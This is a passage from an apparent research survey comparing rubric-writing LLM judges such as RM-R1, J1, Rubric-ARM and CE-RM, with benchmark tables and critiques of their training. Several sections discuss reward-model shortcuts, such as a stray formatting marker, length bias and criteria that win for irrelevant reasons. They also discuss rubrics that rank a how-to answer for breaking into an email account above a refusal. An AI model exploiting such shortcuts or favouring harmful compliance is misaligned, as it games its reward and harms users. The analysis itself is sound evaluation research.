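RM-R1 first classifies the request. For math, code or multi-step reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. For chat requests, which include safety questions and rewriting for style, it writes a weighted rubric, explains its choices, and evaluates both answers by quoting or summarizing them. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a rubric would add little in math because correctness is what matters there.

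RM-R1's supervised stage distills evaluations from two stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluated about 8,700 pairs and got roughly a quarter of them wrong, mostly harder chat comparisons. The researchers gave each failed evaluation to OpenAI's o3 with the correct answer and asked for a corrected version. For those pairs, RM-R1 therefore learned from criteria that o3 wrote to support a verdict it already knew. In the reinforcement stage, RM-R1 trained on another 64,000 pairs, writing seven evaluations of each.

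Chen and colleagues also removed one source, which made up about 30% of a large preference dataset, because every rejected answer in it contained a stray formatting marker that none of the chosen answers had. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, whatever criteria it wrote. Subtler patterns of the same kind are harder to notice.

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, they trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them on *RewardBench*:

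| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement, no rubrics requested | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Reinforcement with rubrics and sorting of requests | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation first, then all of the above (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

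(The paper labels the three middle versions "Cold Start RL", meaning that they had no supervised stage.)

Reinforcing a judge whose instructions didn't ask for a rubric produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Asking for a rubric added 0.6 points, sorting the requests 0.7, and distillation 0.6. These three gains are small. The half point that distillation added on Chat Hard, for example, amounts to about two of its 456 pairs. Distillation helped most clearly on the easier chat questions, where reinforcement alone had made the judge worse.

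Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement alone is insufficient, both because of the scores and because training was less stable without distillation. In a 14-billion-parameter version trained without distillation, the reward dropped sharply near the end, while the distilled model improved steadily.

### The sickle-cell example

The paper's main evidence about the criteria themselves is a single case. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A gives a bare list of eleven, including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss. Chatbot B describes the disease, explains seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. Two judges, one trained with reinforcement alone and the other with the full recipe, wrote these rubrics:

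| | Reinforcement alone | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Relevance 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity and organization 30% | Accuracy 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity and organization 20%, helpfulness 10% |
| Main reason | A's list is relevant, wide-ranging and clear | Some symptoms on A's list are not typical |
| Verdict | A | B (correct) |

Chen and colleagues call the first rubric superficial because it leaves out accuracy, the most important thing in a medical answer. They write that RM-R1's ability to write good rubrics for specific questions "stems from the knowledge acquired during the distillation". They also say that weaker models trained with reinforcement alone often "fail to explore high-quality rubrics" for chat. This fits how GRPO works, because a criterion has to appear in some of the judge's own evaluations before a reward can strengthen it.

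So the researchers credit the teacher models, not reinforcement, for the good rubrics. But their example doesn't establish this, because it compares a judge trained only with reinforcement to one trained with both distillation and reinforcement, and leaves out a judge trained only with distillation. A distillation-only judge might have written the same rubric as RM-R1, or a better or worse one.

RM-R1's rubric is also less specific than the researchers suggest. Accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity and helpfulness would suit almost any factual question, and they resemble the fixed list in the MT-Bench prompt. A rubric written for this question might have included whether the answer mentions the episodes of severe pain typical of sickle-cell disease. The judge also made a factual error, even though accuracy was one of its criteria. One of the two symptoms it objected to was vision loss, which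 the disease can cause by damaging the retina.

### What RM-R1's "SFT" baseline tests

Another table in the paper compares RM-R1, which was trained with reinforcement, with a supervised model labeled "Instruct + SFT". Averaged over three tests, RM-R1 scores 81.2 and the supervised model scores 77.4. The supervised model learned to output only the final answer, from examples that contained no criteria or reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that training a judge to write evaluations helps, but not that reinforcement is the best way to do it.

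A second baseline learned from the teachers' evaluations through distillation, then trained on final answers alone. Its score fell from 79.2 after distillation to 77.8 after the second stage.

That 79.2 is the fairer comparison for RM-R1's 81.2, since both judges learned to write rubrics from the same teachers. The difference is 2.0 points, about half the gap in the first comparison. Some of that difference may come from extra data, because the reinforcement stage used over seven times as many pairs as distillation, and Chen and colleagues didn't train a judge to imitate written evaluations of all those pairs.

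Combining results from the two papers gives a rough idea of what each stage contributes:

| | Neither stage | Supervised stage only | Reinforcement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, average of four tests | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1 (32 billion parameters), *RewardBench* | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

In both cases, either stage alone provides more than half of the combined gain, so the two must largely improve the same verdicts. These figures can't show whether they also lead to the same criteria. *RewardBench* may not be the best benchmark for finding differences, since the model that learned only final answers scored 90.9 there, half a point below RM-R1. On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation, it scored 65.9 to RM-R1's 73.0.

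Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement to help. It can give a judge a much stronger incentive to abandon a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer. Supervised examples are usually filtered for quality, so the shortcut might fail on only 1% of them but on 10% of the cases used in reinforcement. Abandoning it would then improve the supervised objective by just 0.01 but the expected reward by 0.10.

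The argument is valid if the filter removes most of the cases where the shortcut fails. That is plausible for methods that discard failed evaluations, but less clear for RM-R1, where the researchers kept the pairs that Claude got wrong and had o3 correct them. The argument also covers only shortcuts that lead to wrong verdicts. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, reinforcement does not discourage the judge from choosing by length.

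### J1 and the judges that followed

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to two Llama chat models, without distillation, using 22,000 pairs made without human labels. For 5,000 math problems, the rejected answer was wrong. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model slightly altered the request and answered the altered version, so the rejected answer was decent but addressed the wrong question. These pairs are easy to make, but they probably teach a judge more about relevance than about tone or style.

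J1 also addresses position bias, the tendency of judges to change their verdict when the two answers swap places. One version is rewarded only if its verdict is right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 36.8% to 28.7% on a test with checkable answers. Another version scores each answer separately and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. This version can't have a position bias, but it gave both answers the same score 9.4% of the time.

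The larger J1 model outperformed a model trained from the same base on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, J1 picked the better response in both presentation orders for 60.0% of pairs, compared with 46.0% for the other model. This is a strong result for reinforcement without a teacher, but the other model had learned general reasoning, not how to judge or write rubrics.

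Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck its conclusions, even when prompted only to think. Prompting it to plan the evaluation first made little difference to its scores. So a judge may not need a teacher, or even an instruction, to start writing criteria, though this doesn't show that the criteria are good. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the gains were mostly on questions with checkable answers, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On human preferences between chatbot answers, it rose from 65.9% to 66.3%.

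By late 2026, newer designs had overtaken these judges on average. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared many judges on eleven sets of preference pairs. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 65.6%. Their own system, ReVeR, averaged 69.1% using a separate rubric writer and a judge that can run code, each with only 4 billion parameters. Its biggest advantage was in checking whether answers follow instructions, such as a required number of words. RM-R1 still did better on ordinary *RewardBench* chat, with 95.3% to ReVeR's 85.4%. On the chat part of RubricBench, a newer test, RM-R1 chose correctly between two answers only 40.6% of the time, compared with 52.3% for ReVeR.

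Comparisons across years also reflect progress in the underlying models. The 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and Wang used to build ReVeR averaged 57.0% before any training as a judge, about the same as the best 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReVeR's general-purpose teacher model, averaged 71.7% with the same instructions and tools, higher than any specialized judge that evaluated each answer once.

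A judge that writes criteria can also do worse with them than without them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports scores for the 4-billion-parameter version of Rubric-RM, whose rubric generator and judge both learned by imitation. With rubrics from its own generator, the judge scored 51.3 on *RewardBench 2* and 71.7 on *RewardBench*. With no rubric, it scored 56.5 and 78.7.

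## What changes when the rubric writer is trained separately from the judge?

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 read both answers before writing any criteria, so they can tailor the criteria to the answer they already favor. A generator that sees only the prompt, like Rubric-RM's, can't do this.

Separating the rubric writer from the judge also makes the training signal more precise. When one model writes the criteria and the comparison in a single text, both share one reward, so a model that writes good criteria but then misreads an answer becomes less likely to write those criteria again. If the rubric writer and the judge are separate, developers can hold one fixed while they reward the other.

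Training the rubric writer separately doesn't remove bias, though. If the people who labeled the training pairs tended to choose longer answers, the rubric writer can learn that "the response should be comprehensive" usually favors the answer they chose, and include it in the rubric for every prompt.

### What a rubric gains and loses by not seeing the answers

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, tested the effect of hiding the answers before they trained anything. They had Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, score answers one at a time in three ways:

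| Test | Answers per prompt | No criteria requested | New criteria for each answer | One set of criteria from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

When the model writes new criteria for each answer, it may grade one note to Dana on warmth and the other on usefulness, and then the two scores aren't comparable. Shared criteria avoid this, and they helped more on the tests with more answers per prompt. (Three tests are few, and they differ in other ways too.)

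*Beyond Rubrics* found that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged worse when it used rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Its score on *RewardBench 2* fell from 57.0 with no rubric to 50.6. The researchers had another model classify a sample of the failures, and the most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). They attribute most of these problems to writing the rubrics without seeing the answers. Hu and colleagues' setup may tolerate flawed rubrics better, because their judge can adjust a score for something the criteria missed.

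Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Support Vector Rubrics*, that models asked for a rubric list general qualities, such as clarity and completeness, which don't help when both answers have them. Their system also sees only the prompt, but it picks criteria from a bank built by asking what separated the better answer from the worse one in earlier pairs. On RubricBench, this raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, from 59.0% with self-generated rubrics to 82.8%. So a generator may not need to see the answers if its training has taught it which differences tend to matter.

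### How Rubric-ARM trains its two parts

Reinforcement learning is another way to teach rubric writing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, in which a generator writes rubrics from the prompt alone and a judge applies them. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and evaluations in a supervised warm-up, much as Rubric-RM did.

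Preference pairs come with a label for the better answer but no label for the right rubric. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the rubric as a "latent action", a choice the system makes on the way to its verdict that the data can't mark as right or wrong. Both parts share one objective, which is to maximize

E[ 1(o = o\*) ]

Here o is the judge's verdict after reading the prompt, the two answers and the rubric, and o\* is the label. 1(o = o\*) is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the expected share of correct verdicts.

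Xu and colleagues train the rubric generator and the judge in turns so that neither has to learn while the other is changing. They train the judge first, using one rubric per prompt that the frozen generator writes and the judge reuses throughout the phase. The judge writes seven evaluations of each pair and earns a reward for a correct verdict, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion, justifying its decision and naming a winner.

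Then the judge stays frozen while the generator writes six rubrics for each prompt. The judge gives one verdict with each rubric, always choosing its most probable next token. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of the six rubrics for the condolence note lead the judge to Reply A. GRPO makes those four more likely and the other two less likely. Since the judge and the answers are the same every time, any difference in reward comes from the rubrics. The whole cycle runs three times, each on a new part of the data.

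A useless criterion is still rewarded when the rubric it appears in is rewarded. The generator also learns what works with this particular judge, so it may drop a good criterion that the judge keeps misapplying.

A more basic problem is that a criterion can separate two answers but have little to do with the request. Reply A mentions work and Reply B doesn't, so "the note mentions work" would lead to the right verdict and earn full reward, although the user never asked for that. Liu and Wang, who trained ReVeR's generator with a similar reward and a fixed judge, make this distinction and measure a rubric's fidelity to the task separately. The generator in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is also rewarded when another language model rates its rubric highly. That might discourage irrelevant criteria, but only the reward for ranking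 reports correctly is based directly on human comparisons.

### Why the judge goes first

Xu and colleagues justify the order with an argument about noise. Reinforcement learning uses a limited number of samples to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which to change a model's weights. If this estimate varies a lot from sample to sample, training can become unstable.

With the rubric r held fixed, suppose the judge is right with probability p. The variance of the judge's gradient is then

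p(1 − p) ‖u_j‖²

where ‖u_j‖ measures how strongly the probability of the correct verdict responds to the judge's weights. The generator's gradient has two sources of variance:

E[ p(r)(1 − p(r)) ‖u_r‖² ] + Var[ p(r) u_r ]

Here u_r is the corresponding quantity for the generator. The first term comes from randomness in the judge's verdict. The second arises because different rubrics pull the generator in different directions, and it is zero for the judge because its rubric doesn't change.

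The generator's extra term doesn't guarantee that its total is larger, since u_r could be much smaller than u_j. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that

‖u_r‖ / ‖u_j‖ > √( (1 − p) / (1 − p + C₁p) )

where C₁, a number between 0 and 1, grows with the disagreement between rubrics. If p is 0.7 and C₁ is 0.5, for example, the right side is about 0.68, so the generator's gradient must be more than 68% as large as the judge's. Under this assumption, the generator's updates are always noisier. The researchers consider it mild because both models write texts of similar length with the same vocabulary, but they support it by this reasoning and not by measuring the gradients.

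Even if the assumption holds, the theorem compares two kinds of update and doesn't address the order of training. The proof also multiplies the gradient by the raw reward of 0 or 1, whereas GRPO first subtracts the group's average, which changes the variance. A simpler argument for training the judge first is that the generator's rewards come from the judge, so a poor judge will often reward the wrong rubrics.

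To test the effect of training order, Xu and colleagues trained the generator first. The average over ten test scores fell from 74.8 to 72.4. Most of the drop came from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The average on the other nine fell by about 0.8 points, and three or four of them improved slightly. Removing the format reward had a similar effect, lowering the overall average to 72.6 and the instruction-following score to 25.6. Training order and the format reward both seem to matter mainly when a judge has to check strict requirements one by one.

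### What the 4.7-point gain measures

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% on tests of reward models, which is the difference in percentage points between Rubric-ARM (74.8) and the imitation-trained Rubric-RM (70.1). Rubric-ARM led the best RM-R1 model, which is four times as large, by only 0.8 points. With five votes each, Rubric-ARM led Rubric-RM by 3.2 points.

Rubric-RM is a sensible baseline because it has the same base model and similar training data. But the paper doesn't report Rubric-ARM's score after its warm-up, and both the rubric writer and the judge were trained, so the 4.7 points could come from better rubrics, better judging or both.

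In one example, Rubric-ARM's advantage over Rubric-RM seems to come from judging. A user asks for exactly two paragraphs about Nextcloud, a file-storage program, that include the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Rubric-RM's rubric has twelve criteria and Rubric-ARM's has eight, but both include the paragraph limit and the keywords. Rubric-RM picks the wrong answer because its judge counts three paragraphs in the correct one, which has two. Rubric-ARM's judge counts correctly and finds that the wrong answer lacks "open-source".

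*Beyond Rubrics* makes it possible to separate the two parts, because it also gave each system's rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge:

| Judge | Rubrics from | *RewardBench 2* | *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-RM | 51.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM | 51.6 | 78.6 |
| Rubric-RM | Rubric-RM | 54.4 | 76.9 |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 60.8 | 79.4 |
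| Rubric-ARM | None | 62.0 | 85.5 |

With the untrained judge, Rubric-ARM's rubrics beat Rubric-RM's by 3.5 points on *RewardBench* but only 0.3 on *RewardBench 2*, so nearly all of the full system's advantage on *RewardBench 2* must come from its judge. The untrained judge did better with no rubrics than with either set. Even Rubric-ARM's own judge did better without the rubrics from the writer trained to work with it.

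The full system was still useful for training other models. Xu and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had Rubric-ARM choose the better one, and trained the model on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward score. They kept a pair only if the verdict was the same in both orders. After several rounds, the results were:

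| Source of the preference labels | IFEval (explicit instructions) | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (chat) | WildBench (varied user requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.4 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.8 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

Rubric-ARM did best on all three, but Rubric-RM had already provided most of the improvement. On the chat tests, for example, Rubric-RM accounted for 10.3 of the 12.4 points.

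The researchers also used Rubric-ARM as the reward for GRPO. Each new answer is compared with a reference answer from the same model, once in each order, and earns half a point per win. This raised an average of instruction and chat scores from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the reward. They didn't run this experiment with Rubric-RM.

### Separate rewards inside one model

CE-RM, the judge Hu and colleagues later trained, shows that one model can write criteria and judge answers as separate steps. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then evaluates each answer individually, giving a mark for each criterion and an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Like Rubric-ARM, it has a supervised warm-up, which uses about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max. Its reinforcement stage uses just 5,700 preference pairs.

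The labels say which answer is better but not what score either deserves. To turn them into rewards, CE-RM writes four sets of criteria for each prompt and, with each set, two evaluations of each answer. Suppose that with one set of criteria, Reply A to Dana scores 8 and 7, and Reply B scores 7.5 and 6. That allows four comparisons between a score for A and a score for B:

| | B scores 7.5 | B scores 6 | Reward for the evaluation of A |
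|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 8 | A wins | A wins | 1.0 |
| A scores 7 | B wins | A wins | 0.5 |
| **Reward for the evaluation of B** | 0.5 | 1.0 | |

A wins three of the four, so this set of criteria gets a reward of 0.75. The reward for each evaluation of A is the fraction of B's scores that are lower than its own score, and the reward for each evaluation of B is the fraction of A's scores that are higher than its own. An evaluation in the wrong format gets zero. GRPO compares sets of criteria only with each other, evaluations of A only with other evaluations of A, and evaluations of B only with other evaluations of B. Training updates criteria writing and evaluation in the same step, whereas Rubric-ARM alternates between them.

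Hu and colleagues also measured how much the improved criteria contributed to the model's gains. Averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the model scored 76.5 after its warm-up and 81.1 after reinforcement learning. When they gave the final model criteria from the warm-up version, it scored 80.0. Better criteria therefore account for about 1.1 of the 4.6 points, and better evaluation for most of the rest. The 1.1 could be an overestimate, because the final model had practiced with its own criteria, which may put the older ones at a slight disadvantage.

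Training with more varied criteria seemed to help the model learn to write them. Four sets of criteria with two evaluations per answer produced an average score of 77.4 on five tests, compared with 75.3 for three sets with three evaluations, which used about the same amount of compute.

Shared criteria made a larger difference when Hu and colleagues used the judge to train another model. With GRPO and eight answers per prompt, CE-RM raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 66.5 to 77.6, while a version of the judge that wrote new criteria for each answer raised it only to 72.1. GRPO depends on comparing scores within a group, so inconsistent criteria probably do more harm in this training than on a test with two answers.

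### Rubric-ARROW and the problem of ties

Rubric-ARM can only compare two answers, which is awkward when a training method needs a score for each of many answers. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted Rubric-ARM's alternating method to a judge that scores one answer at a time. Several of them had also worked on Rubric-ARM.

Yes-or-no marks produce many ties, so for each criterion Rubric-ARROW subtracts the probability the judge assigns to "false" from the probability it assigns to "true". Suppose the judge marks both notes to Dana as fitting on a card, but assigns "true" a probability of 0.95 for Reply A and 0.60 for Reply B. The yes-or-no marks would tie, but the new scores would be 0.90 and 0.20.

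On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, this put 98 of 140 tied pairs in the right order, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, a similar test, it did no better than chance (68 of 115, compared with 67). On both tests, it preserved over 90% of the verdicts that had been correct before.

In the judge's phase, each score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the rejected answer's average score, and each score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. In the generator's phase, a rubric earns a reward if the frozen judge scores the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition. Without the penalty, the average test score was 0.8 points lower.

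Jiang and colleagues report the score before reinforcement, which Xu and colleagues left out. On the same ten scores, Rubric-ARROW rose from 69.3 after its warm-up to 73.1 after reinforcement. This is better evidence for reinforcement than the 4.7 points because the starting model is the same, although it still combines the effects of training the generator and the judge. When the researchers used each version as a reward for GRPO, the trained model's average score rose from 56.1 to 63.6 with the warm-up version and to 65.4 with the final one.

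### The retest that put Rubric-RM ahead

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) introduces another judge, STEP-GRM, and compares it with many older ones. In that comparison, Rubric-RM, which was trained by imitation, averaged 76.3 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, higher than two models trained by reinforcement, Rubric-ARROW (73.9) and Rubric-ARM (72.2). All three were built on Qwen3-8B.

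| | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench*: Chat | 92.2 | 90.8 |
| *RewardBench*: Chat Hard | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| *RewardBench*: Reasoning | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| *RewardBench*: Safety | 83.9 | 59.3 |
| RM-Bench: Chat | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| RM-Bench: Math | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| RM-Bench: Code | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| RM-Bench: Safety | 89.2 | 62.3 |

The reversal comes entirely from the safety scores. Without the two safety rows, Rubric-ARM leads by 84.7 to 82.3 on RewardBench and by 67.5 to 63.6 on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues' ten scores included no safety tests, so the retest reveals a weakness they didn't look for more than it contradicts their results.

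Two other groups found the same weakness. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Rubric-ARM scored 62.8 on RewardBench safety. Sun and colleagues measured 28.8% on the safety part of RubricBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they gave Rubric-ARM's rubrics to GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy on those questions fell from 60.0% with no rubric to 25.0%. Since GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both cases, the drop suggests the rubrics were a cause.

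This may happen because of the hard rules that Rubric-ARM shares with Rubric-RM. If a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account, the natural hard rule is that the answer must explain how to do it. A refusal fails that rule, and the judge is instructed to check the most important objective rule first. Without the rubrics, the judge can recognize a safe answer. Its safety score rose from 62.8 to 88.6 when *Beyond Rubrics* replaced them with a general guide for judging safety questions, based on 100 examples.

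But if this explanation is right, Rubric-RM should do badly too. It did in *Beyond Rubrics*, scoring 57.7 on safety and 76.9 on *RewardBench* overall, behind Rubric-ARM's 79.4. The two retests therefore give roughly similar results for Rubric-ARM but not for Rubric-RM, whose safety scores differ by 26 points.

The difference may come from how Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran Rubric-RM. Their figure of 83.9 is close to the 86.4 that plain Qwen3-8B scored on safety without a rubric in *Beyond Rubrics*. This could happen if they ran the judge without its usual rubrics or with a different prompt. It's also unclear which models they tested, because their appendix credits both Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM to the wrong papers, though this may be only a citation error.

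Other differences in setup seem less important. Chen, Zhao and colleagues limited every evaluation to 2,048 tokens and turned off random sampling, while Xu and colleagues allowed Rubric-ARM's judge 4,096 tokens and used sampling. A shorter limit could cut off some evaluations before the verdict, but that should also lower scores on reasoning questions, where Rubric-ARM did better than Rubric-RM.

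If the 83.9 is right, reinforcement may have caused the weakness on safety. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW both trained on general preference data, where the preferred answer is usually the one that does what the user asked, and both scored poorly on safety in this retest. If the 57.7 is right, the weakness was there before reinforcement, which failed to fix it. Testing Rubric-ARM's warm-up version on safety questions would help decide between these explanations. The models trained against Rubric-ARM are also worth testing, because Xu and colleagues did not measure whether these models had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

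## Does reinforcement produce criteria that the supervised data lacked?

Reinforcement can make a judge more accurate without giving it new criteria, because the judge may apply its old ones more carefully. In CE-RM, Hu and colleagues' judge, better criteria accounted for only about a quarter of the gain from reinforcement. Those criteria weren't necessarily new, because the judge could have learned them all from its teacher and begun to choose them more often after reinforcement.

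### Four meanings of "new"

The claim that a judge has gone beyond its supervised data can mean four things, some much harder to show than others. In this table, "starting model" means the model just before reinforcement, after any supervised stage.

| What is new | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, for a new prompt | The examples include a get-well card and the criterion "offers no medical tips". For Dana's note, the judge writes "gives no unasked-for advice". | No example applies that criterion to that request |
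| The kind of task | The examples cover emails and essays. The judge writes "keeps the rhyme scheme" for a poem. | No example involves a poem |
| The type of criterion | Every criterion in the examples names something to include. The judge starts listing things to leave out. | No example has a criterion of that type, whatever the task |
| The criterion itself, even to the starting model | The judge writes a criterion that the starting model never produces. | The criterion is absent from a very large number of the starting model's samples |

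The search for a matching criterion must compare meanings, since "gives no unasked-for advice" and "doesn't tell Dana how to grieve" are the same criterion. The criterion must also be worth having. One test is whether a fixed judge becomes more accurate on fresh pairs when given the criterion. Another is whether people who know the task accept it as a fair standard.

Attributing new wording or rubrics for new kinds of task to reinforcement also requires comparing the judge with one that had only the supervised stage. Rubric-RM and CDRRM learned by imitation alone, and both write useful rubrics for prompts they never trained on. Finding such rubrics after reinforcement therefore wouldn't show that reinforcement produced them.

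Nobody can strictly prove that the starting model could not have written a criterion, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. But sampling can limit how likely the model was to write it. If a criterion is missing from n independent samples, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At that confidence, 1,000 samples rule out rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

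A criterion can also be accurate without being acceptable to people. For example, "the note mentions work" picks the right reply to Dana, but for no good reason. Liu and Wang tell their rubric generator to keep a criterion only if it follows from the instruction or the type of task, could be met by good answers of quite different kinds, and would still be useful for new answers. These rules would exclude the criterion about work.

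*Rubricon* uses a different check. Before adding a criterion, the model has to try to think of a wrong answer that would pass it and a right answer that would fail it. Looking for a good answer that fails is useful for writing tasks too, but requiring that no bad answer passes is probably too strict there. For example, a cold one-line note would pass a criterion against unasked-for advice, but that doesn't make the criterion a bad one.

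### Why reinforcement might find new criteria, and why it might not

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the teacher's text, so an evaluation with the criterion "gives no unasked-for advice" can earn the full reward even if the teacher never wrote anything similar.

Reinforcement also learns from failures. In the earlier example with eight evaluations of Dana's note, GRPO made "gives practical support" less likely because that criterion appeared mostly in the wrong evaluations. Rejection fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage, imitates only the successes, so it copies any bad steps they contain, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). On the same eight evaluations, rejection fine-tuning would teach the judge to write "gives practical support" one time in five and "is easy to read" every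 time, although "is easy to read" was just as common in the failures.

The main argument against the idea that reinforcement produces new criteria is that it can only strengthen those the judge already samples. This fits the RM-R1 paper, which attributes the model's good rubrics to distillation.

A judge's reward is also an imperfect measure of the quality of its critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, but right verdicts often did too. Penalties therefore go mostly to bad critiques, while rewards go to a mixture of good and bad ones, so reinforcement should be better at removing harmful criteria than at picking out excellent ones.

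### How many chances a criterion gets

Suppose a criterion appears in a fraction p of the judge's evaluations. The probability that a group of eight contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

A criterion that appears in 1% of evaluations has a 7.7% chance of appearing in any given group, so it appears in about 390 of 5,000 groups. A criterion that appears in 0.01% of evaluations appears in only about 4.

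Four evaluations are too few to tell a useful criterion from a lucky one. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time without a criterion and 90% of the time with it. If the judge uses that criterion in four evaluations, it has about a 66% chance of getting all four right. With a useless criterion, which leaves its accuracy at 60%, it still has about a 13% chance, so a judge that writes thousands of rare criteria will produce many useless ones with perfect records. Over 400 evaluations, the difference between 60% and 90% accuracy is unmistakable.

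*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) tests how many chances reinforcement needs, using a puzzle game and small language models trained from scratch. A key usually opens a locked chest but sometimes jams. In a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the best strategy is to try the hammer after the key fails twice. The researchers controlled how often the models saw the switch from key to hammer before reinforcement.

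Across 400 reinforcement runs, whether a model learned to switch could be predicted from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten succeeded. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Models usually learned the switch for all of the test obstacles or none. In one experiment with 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine obstacles, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

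By this standard, 390 groups would be plenty and 4 would almost never be enough. But Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the threshold is specific to their game and training recipe, and judges may well need more. In the game, the hammer is the only way to win once the lock has changed, whereas a judge can pick Reply A using almost any criterion, or none.

Many criteria also matter for only a few requests. If one prompt in fifty calls for a message where unsolicited advice would be unwelcome, 5,000 pairs include 100 of them, and a criterion that appears in 1% of the evaluations of those pairs turns up in about 8 groups. But behavior learned on some cases can carry over to others. In the puzzle game, successful runs also led to tool switching on obstacles where it had hardly ever been tried. Similarly, a judge might learn from emails and essays to penalize anything the user didn't ask for,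 and then apply this to condolence notes.

Developers can give a model more chances to learn a rare criterion by training it for longer or repeating the same problems. In the game, 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the usual training budget learned a switch that no run had learned before. When the models saw the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, the share of successful runs rose from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10.

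Smaller groups also helped, because a second success in the same group adds little. A judge's 40,000 evaluations can form 5,000 groups of 8 or 156 groups of 256. A criterion that appears in 1% of evaluations would turn up in about 390 of the small groups but only about 144 of the large ones.

The most direct method is a cold start, which uses supervised examples to make a criterion more common before reinforcement begins. If these examples raise the criterion from 0.01% of evaluations to 1%, reinforcement can use about 390 groups instead of 4, but the criterion then comes from the supervised data.

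### Does reinforcement teach or only reweight?

Researchers have argued over the same question for reasoning models, mostly in math and code. The standard reference for the optimistic side is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for adding reinforcement to RM-R1 after distillation.

Chu and colleagues trained a model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, directions such as "north" became directions such as "left". The researchers ran each task with text and with images, and these were the success rates under the changed rules:

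| Task | Before | After further supervised training | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
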